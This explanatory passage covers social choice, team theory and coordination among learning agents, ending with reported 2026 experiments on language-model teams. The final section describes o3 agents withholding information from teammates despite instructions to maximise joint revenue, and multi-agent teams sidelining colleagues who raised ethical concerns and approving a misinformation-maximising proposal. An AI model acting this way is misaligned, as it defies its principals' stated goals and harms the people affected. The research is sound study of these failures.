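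If they start with anchovy three times as often as with mushroom, the exchange no longer balances, and David would lose by giving up his veto altogether. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, the pizza is anchovy as often as before, and the only net change is from mushroom to pepperoni, which both want. Once the vetoes are gone, the committee has a complete ranking, and so a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such a group has an incentive to become a single maximiser.

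The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". A committee could instead remember which options it has turned down and refuse to settle for anything that all its members consider worse than one of those options. It could then swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, but would never go back from pepperoni to mushroom. The committee would avoid wasteful sequences of choices without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two.

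Part of this dispute is about what counts as having a utility function. Critch's proof starts from the fact that any efficient policy for two people maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, provided that the machine can randomise. So if the committee's plan is efficient, an observer can find weights that describe it. But the weights that fit its plan for pizza may not fit its plan for something else, and Thornley's rule doesn't require them to. One function can therefore describe what a sensible committee does on a given occasion, even if the committee doesn't follow that function on every occasion.

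Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list its gaps. The members ignore later trades when they vote, yet they sign a contract entirely for the sake of those trades. They must also agree on how often each offer will come up. Because preferences are private, David could exaggerate his liking for anchovy to get a better contract, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that bargaining under such conditions can leave gains unclaimed. Real committees may therefore keep their vetoes for a long time.

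### Votes that invite dishonesty

The Borda count example above also illustrates how voters could gain by lying. If the two voters really preferred Y to X, and X to Z, they got their favourite by pretending to prefer Z to X. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to every voting rule that picks a single winner from any combination of rankings, without using chance, and allows at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator whose favourite among those options always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

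The theorem doesn't mean that voters will often find such an opportunity, since they need to know roughly how the others will vote. Software agents that can gather this information and calculate quickly might find one more easily than people do.

Each way around the theorem gives up one of its assumptions. VCG payments use more information than rankings. When preferences lie along a line, choosing the median ideal means nobody gains by misreporting theirs. If three users want budgets of 10, 20 and 60, the result is 20, and the user who wants 60 gains nothing by asking for 100. A random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite, also gives nobody a reason to name a false one.

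### Combining people's judgements in AI training

Companies that train language models face this problem whenever they ask many people what a good answer looks like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to produce answers like the ones the annotators preferred. The company usually pools all the comparisons without taking into account who made each one.

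In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey methods for handling disagreement among annotators. They note that methods that maximise a social welfare function give results that depend strongly on which function the developer chooses. Other methods treat the annotators as players who may misreport their preferences to influence the model.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, bring the two approaches together. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as length or directness, and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. For a question with two possible answers, let α be the difference between the answers' features and θₙ the weights of person n. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, person n's welfare,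 compared with a model that chooses at random, is (p − ½) θₙ·α. Averaged over all the questions users ask, this becomes

Uₙ = θₙ·ψ, where ψ is the average of (p − ½)α.

The vector ψ is the model's impact, and it is enough to calculate each person's welfare. The main theorem shows that the possible impacts form a convex set, and that a single model can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, any impact that could result from setting p separately for every question. Maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare is then a linear problem, which standard methods can solve. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using a weighted sum.

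The same analysis shows that if users ask the same mix of questions as the annotators judged, a model trained by RLHF on pooled feedback has the same impact as one that answers each question by picking an annotator at random and copying that person's choice. When annotators always choose the answer they prefer, and each is equally likely to judge any question, this is a random dictatorship, which gives annotators no reason to lie but ignores how strongly they feel.

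Suppose two annotators each prefer one answer by 1 point, and a third prefers the other by 10. The pooled model gives the majority's answer two-thirds of the time. Total welfare is (2/3 − 1/2) × (1 + 1 − 10), or about −1.3. Choosing at random would score 0, and always giving the minority's answer would score 4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total when, as here, a few people care a great deal and the majority hardly at all.

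No such extreme pattern appeared in four sets of real judgements, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. But among 2,387 annotators of language-model answers, some ended up worse off than under a random model, whether the developer used RLHF, used a random dictatorship or maximised total welfare.

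A developer can prevent this by setting a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. In the earlier choice between three plans, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 picked Ana's plan and left Ben with nothing. Requiring that Ben get at least 0.6 rules out Ana's plan, and the compromise is the better of the two that remain. Raising Ben's weight from 0.2 to 0.6 has the same effect, because the compromise then scores 0.84, against 0.8 for Ana's plan and 0.6 for the third. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising welfare subject to floors is always the same as maximising a sum with extra weight on the people who need protection. In the data, stricter floors lowered average welfare, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

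All of this assumes that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. The assumption still allows for combinations, such as being both short and polite, because a developer can add a feature for each one. But if the features leave out something people care about, or if training changes how the model represents answers, the guarantees hold only for the approximation. The researchers reduced each answer in the language-model data to 15 features, and they do not claim that 15 would be enough in practice. The developer also needs to know roughly which questions users will ask.

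Whoever trains the model still has to choose the weights and the floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a company using RLHF already sets the weights when it decides whom to hire as annotators.

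## Does a shared objective lead separate agents to its optimum?

Suppose the weights are settled and every agent receives the same total, G, as its payoff. The designer then uses G both to judge outcomes and to instruct each agent, but the agents' combined choices may not maximise G. They did in the second cluster game, where sharing was each agent's better choice whatever the other did. In many other games, a team can fall far short of the highest G even though every member aims only to maximise it.

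### The best plan is an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one

Team theory studies people who share a goal but act separately, usually on different information. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who developed it, pointed out in 1972 that the best joint strategy in a common-payoff game is always a Nash equilibrium. Everyone's payoff is G, so if one agent could gain by changing only its own part, G would rise too, which is impossible because the best joint strategy already maximises G.

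An equilibrium of a common-payoff game need not be the team's optimum. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) explains that team theorists call an equilibrium of these games "person-by-person optimal", meaning that no member can improve the result alone. The two drones that ignored the site worth 20 were at such an equilibrium because neither could survey that site alone.

Radner found conditions in 1962 under which the gap disappears. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) states his theorem as requiring a team cost that is convex and differentiable in the members' actions, plus some technical conditions. If the team has a payoff G instead of a cost, G must be dome-shaped with no sharp edges. The theorem applies only to static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member sees.

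Two robots lifting a table show why sharp edges matter. Let x and y be the heights of the two ends, each between 0 and 1 metre, and let

G = x + y − 2|x − y|,

so the team wants the table high but level. With both ends on the floor, G is 0. A robot that lifts its end by 0.1 alone changes G by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so both robots leave the table where it is, although lifting together would raise G to 2. If the penalty for tilting is (x − y)² instead, the first 0.1 changes G by 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. One robot lifts a little, the other gains by catching up, and they can reach the top without ever agreeing to move together.

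### The climbing game

Many choices are discrete, so agents have no gradient to follow. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied two learners in a game they called the climbing game. Each cell of the payoff table gives the amount each agent receives. The averages are what each action earns when the partner chooses among the three actions at random.

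| | B: first | B: second | B: third | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: first** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **A: second** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **A: third** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| **B's average** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents choose their first action. But while they are learning, both are still trying out different actions. If B tries its three actions equally often, A's first action averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, while its third averages (0 + 6 + 5)/3, or about 3.7. B's third action also has the best average, so both agents drift towards their third actions. Against a partner who always chooses its third action, the first action still scores less than the third (0 instead of 5), and the agents now have fewer chances to discover that their first actions together yield 11. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. If B splits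 its other choices evenly between its second and third actions, it must choose its first about 65% of the time before A's first action becomes A's best.

Claus and Boutilier's agents used Q-learning. Each agent kept an estimate of every action's payoff and moved it part of the way towards each new result. They explored a lot at first and later mostly chose the action with the highest estimate. They began at the pair (third, third), which gave a payoff of 5. B then found that its second action gave 6 as long as A kept choosing its third. After B switched, A found that its own second action gave 7. They stopped there because an agent that tries its first action alone gets −30.

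Claus and Boutilier argue that learners of this kind almost certainly reach an equilibrium, provided they keep trying every action but explore less and less over time. They do not claim it will be the best one. Agents that could observe their partner's actions and learn the whole table did little better in their tests, because they still valued each action by what the partner had been doing.

Centralised training did not solve this problem when *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested it on the climbing game. A critic is the part of a learning algorithm that estimates how good each action is. Agents trained with a central critic, which could represent all nine payoffs, settled on (third, third), as did agents with separate critics. The paper proves that, with accurate critics, the two methods push each agent in the same direction on average, and that the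 central critic's updates are at least as noisy as those from separate critics. Although the central critic learns that (first, first) has a payoff of 11, each agent's update still averages over its partner's actions. A single controller that chose both actions always found (first, first).

Agents do better here if they are optimistic, judging each action by the best payoff it could bring. A then values its three actions at 11, 7 and 6, B values its own at 11, 7 and 5, and both choose the first. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that a modern version of this approach earned 275 over 25 rounds, or 11 a round, while the methods it was compared with earned between 150 and 175.

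But optimism fails when two outcomes are equally good. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, the agents get 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, and a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. Two optimistic agents value both actions at 10 and may pick different ones. Weighting each action's best payoff by how likely the partner was to choose the matching action solved the problem in their test. Optimism is also risky when payoffs are noisy, because an agent that remembers only the best result can overrate an action that did well once by chance. The climbing game remains a standard test, and *QSIM* (2026) notes that many algorithms still miss its optimum.

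### Teams of identical agents

Agents that run the same program also have difficulty taking different roles. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one.

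Suppose both taxis follow the same rule, which is to serve the work group with probability p. They serve different groups with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is

G = 1 + 2p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 1/2, where each taxi tosses a fair coin and G is 1.5. If one taxi changes its rule while the other keeps tossing the coin, they still choose different groups half the time, so G stays at 1.5. But if they change together, so that one always serves the work group and the other always serves the home group, G rises to 2. Even a small joint change helps. If one taxi serves the work group with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, they choose different groups 52% of the time and G is 1.52.

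Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of the first half of this. A common-payoff game is symmetric if swapping the agents' strategies doesn't change the payoff. In such a game, a strategy used by every agent is a local optimum if no small change to it, made by all the agents together, raises G. Every such local optimum is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, even if the change is large.

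The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one of n agents could raise G by g if it alone switched to some action. Now let every agent switch to that action with a small probability ε. Exactly one agent switches with a probability of about nε, which raises G by g. Two or more switch with a probability of at most n²ε²/2, and this can do only limited damage, say D. The average change in G is therefore roughly

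nεg − (n²ε²/2)D,

which is positive when ε is small enough, because ε² shrinks faster than ε. So a small change made by all the agents would have raised G, and the strategy was not a local optimum after all.

This is reassuring for a company that trains one model and runs many copies. The copies needn't start in the same place, as long as each is equally likely to start in any of the possible positions. Once training reaches a local optimum, no user who shares the team's goal has a reason to alter one copy. The result also holds approximately if the payoffs differ slightly. But if the copies keep learning separately, they can still end up far from the best outcome by pursuing every small gain, as the traveller's dilemma showed.

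The theorem does not guarantee a high payoff. The penalty game is symmetric, and its middle action gives a payoff of 2 when both agents choose it and 0 when only one does. Always choosing that action is a local optimum, although a payoff of 10 is available. In the taxi game, the agents reach the best symmetric strategy and still lose 0.5. The theorem also implies that such a shortfall is harder to repair, because retraining one copy at a time cannot help and at least two must change together.

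An equilibrium also need not be a local optimum. If both groups of passengers are so large that each needs both taxis, the payoff might be 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. If each taxi chooses by tossing a coin, the expected payoff is 0.5 and neither can improve on this alone, but this is the worst symmetric strategy. If both raise their probability of going to work to 0.6, the expected payoff rises to 0.52.

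Emmons and colleagues also found that, leaving aside certain special cases, a symmetric optimum is stable under small changes that make the agents different if and only if no agent chooses at random. They ran learning algorithms on games with two to five players and two to five actions each. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best symmetric strategy they found involved chance, and so was unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on size. In games built to reward everyone for choosing the same action, it was never unstable. These games are small and artificial, but the results suggest that assigning roles will often be worthwhile.

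Assigning roles isn't always worth the trouble. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b while the other nine choose c. If the robots can't be told apart, their best chance of earning the larger reward is for each to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. Even then, exactly one chooses b only 39% of the time, so they do much better by all choosing a.

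### When the agents see different things

In all these games the agents knew, or could learn, everything relevant except one another's choices. When each agent has information the others lack, they can lose reward that no amount of learning would recover. *On Centralized Critics* gives an example in which two agents each see their own coin toss and must guess the other's. They get 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. Their average is 0 whatever they do, but it would be 10 if each told the other its result.

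In the coin example, the agents can learn what they don't know only through a message. More often, one agent's action changes what another sees, so the action can inform the other agent as well as have a direct effect. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem that shows how much this complicates pursuing a shared goal.

A number x comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees x and can shift it by any amount u, at a cost that we can set at 0.04u². The second controller doesn't see x. It sees the shifted number x + u blurred by noise with a standard deviation of 1, and must estimate x + u. The team pays the square of the error, so its total cost is

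0.04u² + (x + u − estimate)².

Engineers would normally expect the best strategy here to be linear, meaning that each controller multiplies what it observes by a fixed number. When costs are quadratic and noise follows a bell curve, linear strategies are optimal for a single controller that remembers its observations, and also for static teams. With linear strategies, the lowest average cost the two controllers can reach is about 0.96. Leaving x alone gives almost exactly this cost, all of it from the second controller's errors. If x is cancelled completely, the shifts alone bring the cost to 1.

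Witsenhausen's two-point strategy has less than half that cost. The first controller moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, which adds about 0.40 to the average cost. The second controller then only has to tell 5 from −5, and noise will almost never cause it to confuse them. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) describes the first controller as communicating more clearly because its signals are easier to distinguish.

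*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) points out that dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step, does not apply because the second controller lacks the first one's observation. Radner's theorem for static teams does not apply either, because the first controller's strategy affects what the second sees. A pair of strategies can be person-by-person optimal, meaning that neither controller can improve the result by changing only its own strategy, and still not be the best pair.

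The problem has remained open for decades. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2020), in *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies*, numerically solved existing equations for exact person-by-person optimal strategies. But good strategies are easier to find than the best one. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, studied two variants, one with bounded noise and one with an adversary. In both, strategies that round to separate values can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor and are always within a constant factor of the optimum.

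### How hard it is to find the best plan

A designer might avoid the problems of learning by computing the best joint plan centrally and giving each agent its part. The agents would still act on their own observations, so the plan must specify what each agent does after any observations it might make. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) worked out how hard it is for a computer to decide, from a description of the task, whether any such plan reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps.

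| Who acts, and on what information | Complexity | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with exact algorithms |
| Two or more agents with separate partial views | NEXP-complete | Most likely doubly exponential |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need far more time. NEXP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if finding one takes longer. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. Nobody has proved that any PSPACE problem needs more than polynomial time, but some NEXP problems provably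 do. So no general method for planning a team of this kind can always run in polynomial time.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible plans, which grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each agent has two possible observations and two actions at every step. Over three steps, an agent could face 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories. A plan assigns an action to each history, so each agent has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible plans. Two agents then have about 268 million pairs of plans, and over five steps they have about 2 × 10³⁷.

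A single agent with a partial view also has a huge number of plans, but it doesn't have to compare them all. It can summarise what it has seen as a probability for each possible state of the world, and use those probabilities to choose its next action. A member of a team can't do this, because its best action also depends on what its partner will do, which depends on what its partner has seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the increase in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to this lack of a common belief about the state.

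Bernstein and colleagues prove their result by encoding a puzzle as a planning task. The puzzle is to cover a large grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The task randomly picks two squares and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The team is penalised if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. Since neither agent knows which square the other has, they can be certain to avoid the penalty only if both have worked out the same tiling of the whole grid. Picking two squares on a grid with 1,024 squares per side takes 40 coin tosses, so a task of about 40 steps can encode a puzzle with more than a million tiles.

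With three or more agents, the problem is just as hard even if their observations together always reveal the full state. The proof adds a third agent that sees everything but can do nothing. So the difficulty comes from how information is distributed among the agents, as well as from how much is missing.

These results concern exact optima in the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier classes, including some in which agents pursue definite goals and a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time. Finding a plan that is good but not optimal may also be much easier, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

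### What conventions, messages and pooled information cost

The taxi example has the simplest remedy, a convention such as "the taxi with the lower registration number serves the work group". This raises G from 1.5 to 2 without the taxis exchanging messages on the day. But identical programs need some label that tells them apart, and someone has to choose the convention in advance. If the lower-numbered taxi breaks down, the other will still drive home and leave the work group waiting unless the convention covers that case. A taxi from another company may not be programmed with the convention.

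In the climbing game, a convention helps only if its author already knows which pair of actions is best. If not, the agents could use messages to agree on which pair to try next. They would find the best payoff, 11, after at most nine trials if the payoffs contain no noise, though two of the nine pairs have a payoff of −30. A larger team has far too many joint actions to try them all, so it would need a way to choose which changes to try together.

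Pooled information removes the most serious difficulty. If every agent immediately sees everything the others see, the team is equivalent to one large agent, and the complexity falls from NEXP to PSPACE, or to P if the pooled observations reveal the full state. In Witsenhausen's problem, if the second controller could see x, it would know the answer exactly, the first could leave x alone, and the cost would fall from 0.40 to 0. But real channels are slow, noisy or expensive, and Grover and Sahai argue that the core difficulty remains when the controllers have a separate channel between them. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. When messages are limited or costly, the planner has to decide what to send as well as how to act.

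Waiting for information also delays a decision, which can reduce its value. According to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), Marschak and Radner analysed this trade-off between complete and timely information. Suppose the first report from a colleague improves a decision's value by 5, the second by 3 and the third by 1, while waiting for each one reduces it by 2. The team gains 3 by waiting for one report, 4 for two and 3 for all three, so it should act after the second report.

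Many teams can share old observations even if they can't share new ones in time. The common information approach uses these shared observations. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) calls it the most effective of the three main methods for team problems. In this approach, an imaginary planner sees only the information that every agent has, and gives each agent a rule that assigns an action to each possible private observation. This turns the team's problem into one for a single decision maker who chooses rules instead of actions. An agent with one private yes-or-no observation and two actions has only 4 possible rules. With ten such observations it has 2¹⁰²⁴, so the method is practical only if the agents share their observations before many accumulate.

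## Experiments in which language-model agents share a goal

The learners and controllers in the last section all tried to maximise G, and fell short because of one another's choices or because they lacked information. A language model may not act on the goal at all, because it receives the goal as a sentence in a prompt, after training has already given it habits. Several experiments published in 2026 gave teams of models a common goal, or something close to one, and measured what they did.

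### Helping when it costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) made cooperation as easy as they could. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds and together hold 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and it needs four pieces to submit each one. A public directory shows who holds what. In its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit tasks as often as it likes, without penalty. The sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. Every agent's prompt includes instructions to maximise "the system's overall revenue" and to cooperate with the others.

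The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A scripted team averaged 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling. For each of eight models from 2025, the table shows the tasks its team finished as a percentage of that ceiling, averaged over five runs.

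| | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated | Sharing bonus | Explicit protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 | 81 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 | 62 | 69 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 | 63 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46 | 70 | 75 | 67 | 82 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 | 77 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30 | 86 | 26 | 33 | 37 |
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 | 31 |
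| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 10 |

An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits. If it cared only about that revenue, it would have no reason to send or withhold a piece, so a team in which nobody shared would be in equilibrium. Sharing raises the total, so an agent that followed the instruction would always share. The experiment therefore shows which of these two goals the models act on.

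Agents may score low in normal play because they refuse to help or because they are bad at asking for help. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. The system either sent every request that an agent ought to make, which ruled out poor asking as the cause of any remaining shortfall, or answered every request truthfully, which ruled out unhelpful teammates.

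Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 have opposite problems. Flash reaches 86% when the system asks and Flash only has to answer, but only 26% when the system answers and Flash has to ask. It responds well to requests but is bad at making them. o3 reaches 95% when the system answers and 15% when the system asks. It can do the work, but its copies do not give one another what they need.

The agents also wrote private thoughts before acting. A search for phrases about withholding information or keeping leverage matched 39% of o3's thoughts and none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would make "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Such thoughts may rationalise a choice instead of causing it, but they are consistent with how o3 acted.

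The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to help is weaker. In normal play it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its thoughts contained such phrases. Yet when the system made the requests automatically, which should have helped a willing team, o3-mini's output fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17%. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall in this condition to withheld, delayed or altered information. But o3-mini also submitted only 61% of the tasks it had all the pieces for, compared with 95% in normal play. The automatic requests may have distracted it from its own work.

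### Bonuses and explicit instructions

In another version, each agent earned a bonus of $1,000 for every piece it sent, a tenth of the value of a task. An agent that cared only about its own revenue now had a reason to share. o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. This is what someone who sets each agent's reward separately would hope for, since a small payment to the sender produced a large gain for the team. It also suggests that o3 had been giving the total less weight than the instruction asked. (The bonus existed only as a line in the prompt. Nobody trained the models on it.)

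A third version left the payoffs alone and spelled out the best policy as a three-step protocol: request what you need, send what others request, and submit when ready. o3 improved by 83%, so part of its trouble may have been working out what the goal required. GPT-5-mini doubled its output. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini both gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, although they count as unwilling to cooperate on the automation test. The results therefore only partly support the conclusion of Yadav and colleagues that bonuses help models that won't cooperate and protocols help models that can't carry out the task.

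The prompt also showed each agent a board with everyone's revenue, which might have made the task look like a contest. Hiding the board, public notices and the agents' records of their own earlier thoughts raised output by 49% for GPT-5-mini and 29% for o3-mini. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, although the margins of error overlap. Since three things changed at once, the board alone may not explain the gains.

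Doubling the number of agents to 20 raised the maximum to about 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output rose from 161 to 293, but DeepSeek-R1's stayed at a little over 80. Real teams may do worse because they face difficulties that this experiment left out, such as the overhead of sending messages and conflicting incentives.

### A goal that leaves something out

The news recommender built by Shen and colleagues showed that a team can also pursue its common goal well and still behave worse than one agent would. Ten of their other tasks asked for a business proposal, and they based each of these tasks on conduct that had led a US federal agency to act against a company. One asked how a regional bank could increase its market share and profits, the same problem that led Countrywide Financial into allegedly discriminatory lending and a $335 million settlement.

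Each team consisted of managers, specialists and interns who worked together by email. The single agent received the same request, a list of the roles and an instruction to simulate their discussion. A language model then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on this scale. Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was 2.27 points, so refusals account for only about a fifth of the overall gap. Human annotators rated 74 proposals without knowing who had written them and also gave teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. On the business measure, teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents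 on a scale of the same length.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how teams divide the work. A manager gives each agent a narrow subtask, and constraints left out of its description tend to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that only had to search the web or project revenue did not. Other agents often ignored the concerns, then stopped emailing the agents that had raised them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent reviewing it had built a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal anyway.

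The common goal worked as an instruction, but it omitted part of the standard used to judge the work. The single agents received the same incomplete request and filled the gap with what they had learned in training. Every team member had the same training, so the omission alone can't explain why the teams did worse. Once a manager has split the work, each agent has its own smaller goal, and the team shares the full objective only nominally.

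Adding the missing constraint to the overall goal may therefore not be enough, because the manager would still have to pass it on with every subtask. The second software task supports this. Shen and colleagues describe it as building a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, while minimising both the average cost and the number of missed cases. The teams found policies with a lower average cost that missed more cases. But the task had no scalar objective, because it didn't specify how to weigh the two aims against each other, so the teams and the single agents may also just have chosen different trade-offs.

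The researchers found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in teams. Teams of GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format and did worse on the business goal than single agents. Team structure mattered little across 90 variants that differed in size, roles and who could email whom.

### Copies that know they are copies

If every agent in a team runs the same model, each might predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in one-shot games between two copies of a model, which could not communicate. The prompt told each copy to maximise its own reward and said that its counterpart was running the same model.

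The experiment therefore tests the effect of shared identity rather than of a shared instruction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent told to maximise its own reward has reason to defect unless it treats its choice as evidence about its copy's choice. In games where both players want the same outcome, the two kinds of instruction are equivalent, and the only remaining problem is to choose compatible actions.

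Scores run from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the lowest total at any symmetric equilibrium. In the first cluster game, that equilibrium is mutual hoarding, with a total of 2. Mutual sharing gives the best total, 6, and would score 1. A lopsided outcome gives a total of 4 and would score (4 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.5.

The zero point is easy to beat in some games. Suppose two players get 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. At the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses its favourite option with probability 3/5 and expects 1.2, for a total of 2.4. Two copies that both happen to prefer the label A get a total of 5 without any subtle reasoning about each other.

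Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models on seven kinds of two-player game. Two models released in 2026, both hosted on their developers' servers, did best. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four kinds but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other 11 were small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most of them scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers did not report how the models played without being told about their counterpart, so it is unclear how much that knowledge contributed. The models may also have learned from text to cooperate in games as famous as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

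Several open-weight models did very badly when the two copies had to choose different actions, and three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5. In the earlier taxi game, where two taxis following the same rule do best by tossing coins, a score of −0.5 would mean serving different groups only a quarter of the time instead of half. These models would have done better by tossing coins than they did by reasoning. Similarity helps copies match, but it also leads them to make the same choice when they need to differ.

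Most models also did badly in games between two teams of two or three agents each. With two actions to choose from, two models did clearly better than the rest, which usually scored below zero in several kinds of game. With three actions, nearly every score was negative. An agent with one partner has to predict only one choice, but three agents can divide themselves among three actions in ten ways. The hosted models did not play these games because of the cost, so the results don't show whether stronger models have the same difficulty.

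### Conventions that nobody has agreed

Agents built by different companies can't rely on being alike. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such agents can cooperate at their first meeting without prior agreement. In every game, the agents share a joint reward and are prompted to choose strategies that will work with an unfamiliar partner.

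In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or remove the wall at a cost of 5. Bob then guesses the animal. The pair earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. (Either player can also end the game for a reward of 1 or less.) The light would tell Bob everything if both knew what it meant, but "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions. If Alice signals and Bob shares her convention with probability p, the expected reward is

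10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only if p is above 3/4. Strangers have no reason to be that confident, so Alice should remove the wall.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that neither convention was better, then chose "on means cat" as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on means dog" was natural, and the pair lost 10. Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it.

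Unlike the copies of o3 that held back information, these agents tried to earn the joint reward, but they overestimated how much their partner would think like them. Telling them that they were playing with an identical copy made this worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but when told this it did so only about 5% of the time and switched on the light the rest of the time. Switching on the light would have been a good strategy if copies shared a fixed idea of the natural convention. Gemini 3 Pro used its convention consistently and coordinated well with itself, but most models were not consistent in this way.

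The wording of a game changed the results even when the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the choice was between a red and a blue light than when it was between on and off. In another game, the agents wrote programs to play for them, and two agents had to pick the same lever. One lever gave a reward of 1.01, and another gave slightly less but had a big red arrow beside it. Either lever worked if both agents chose it. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one with the higher reward.

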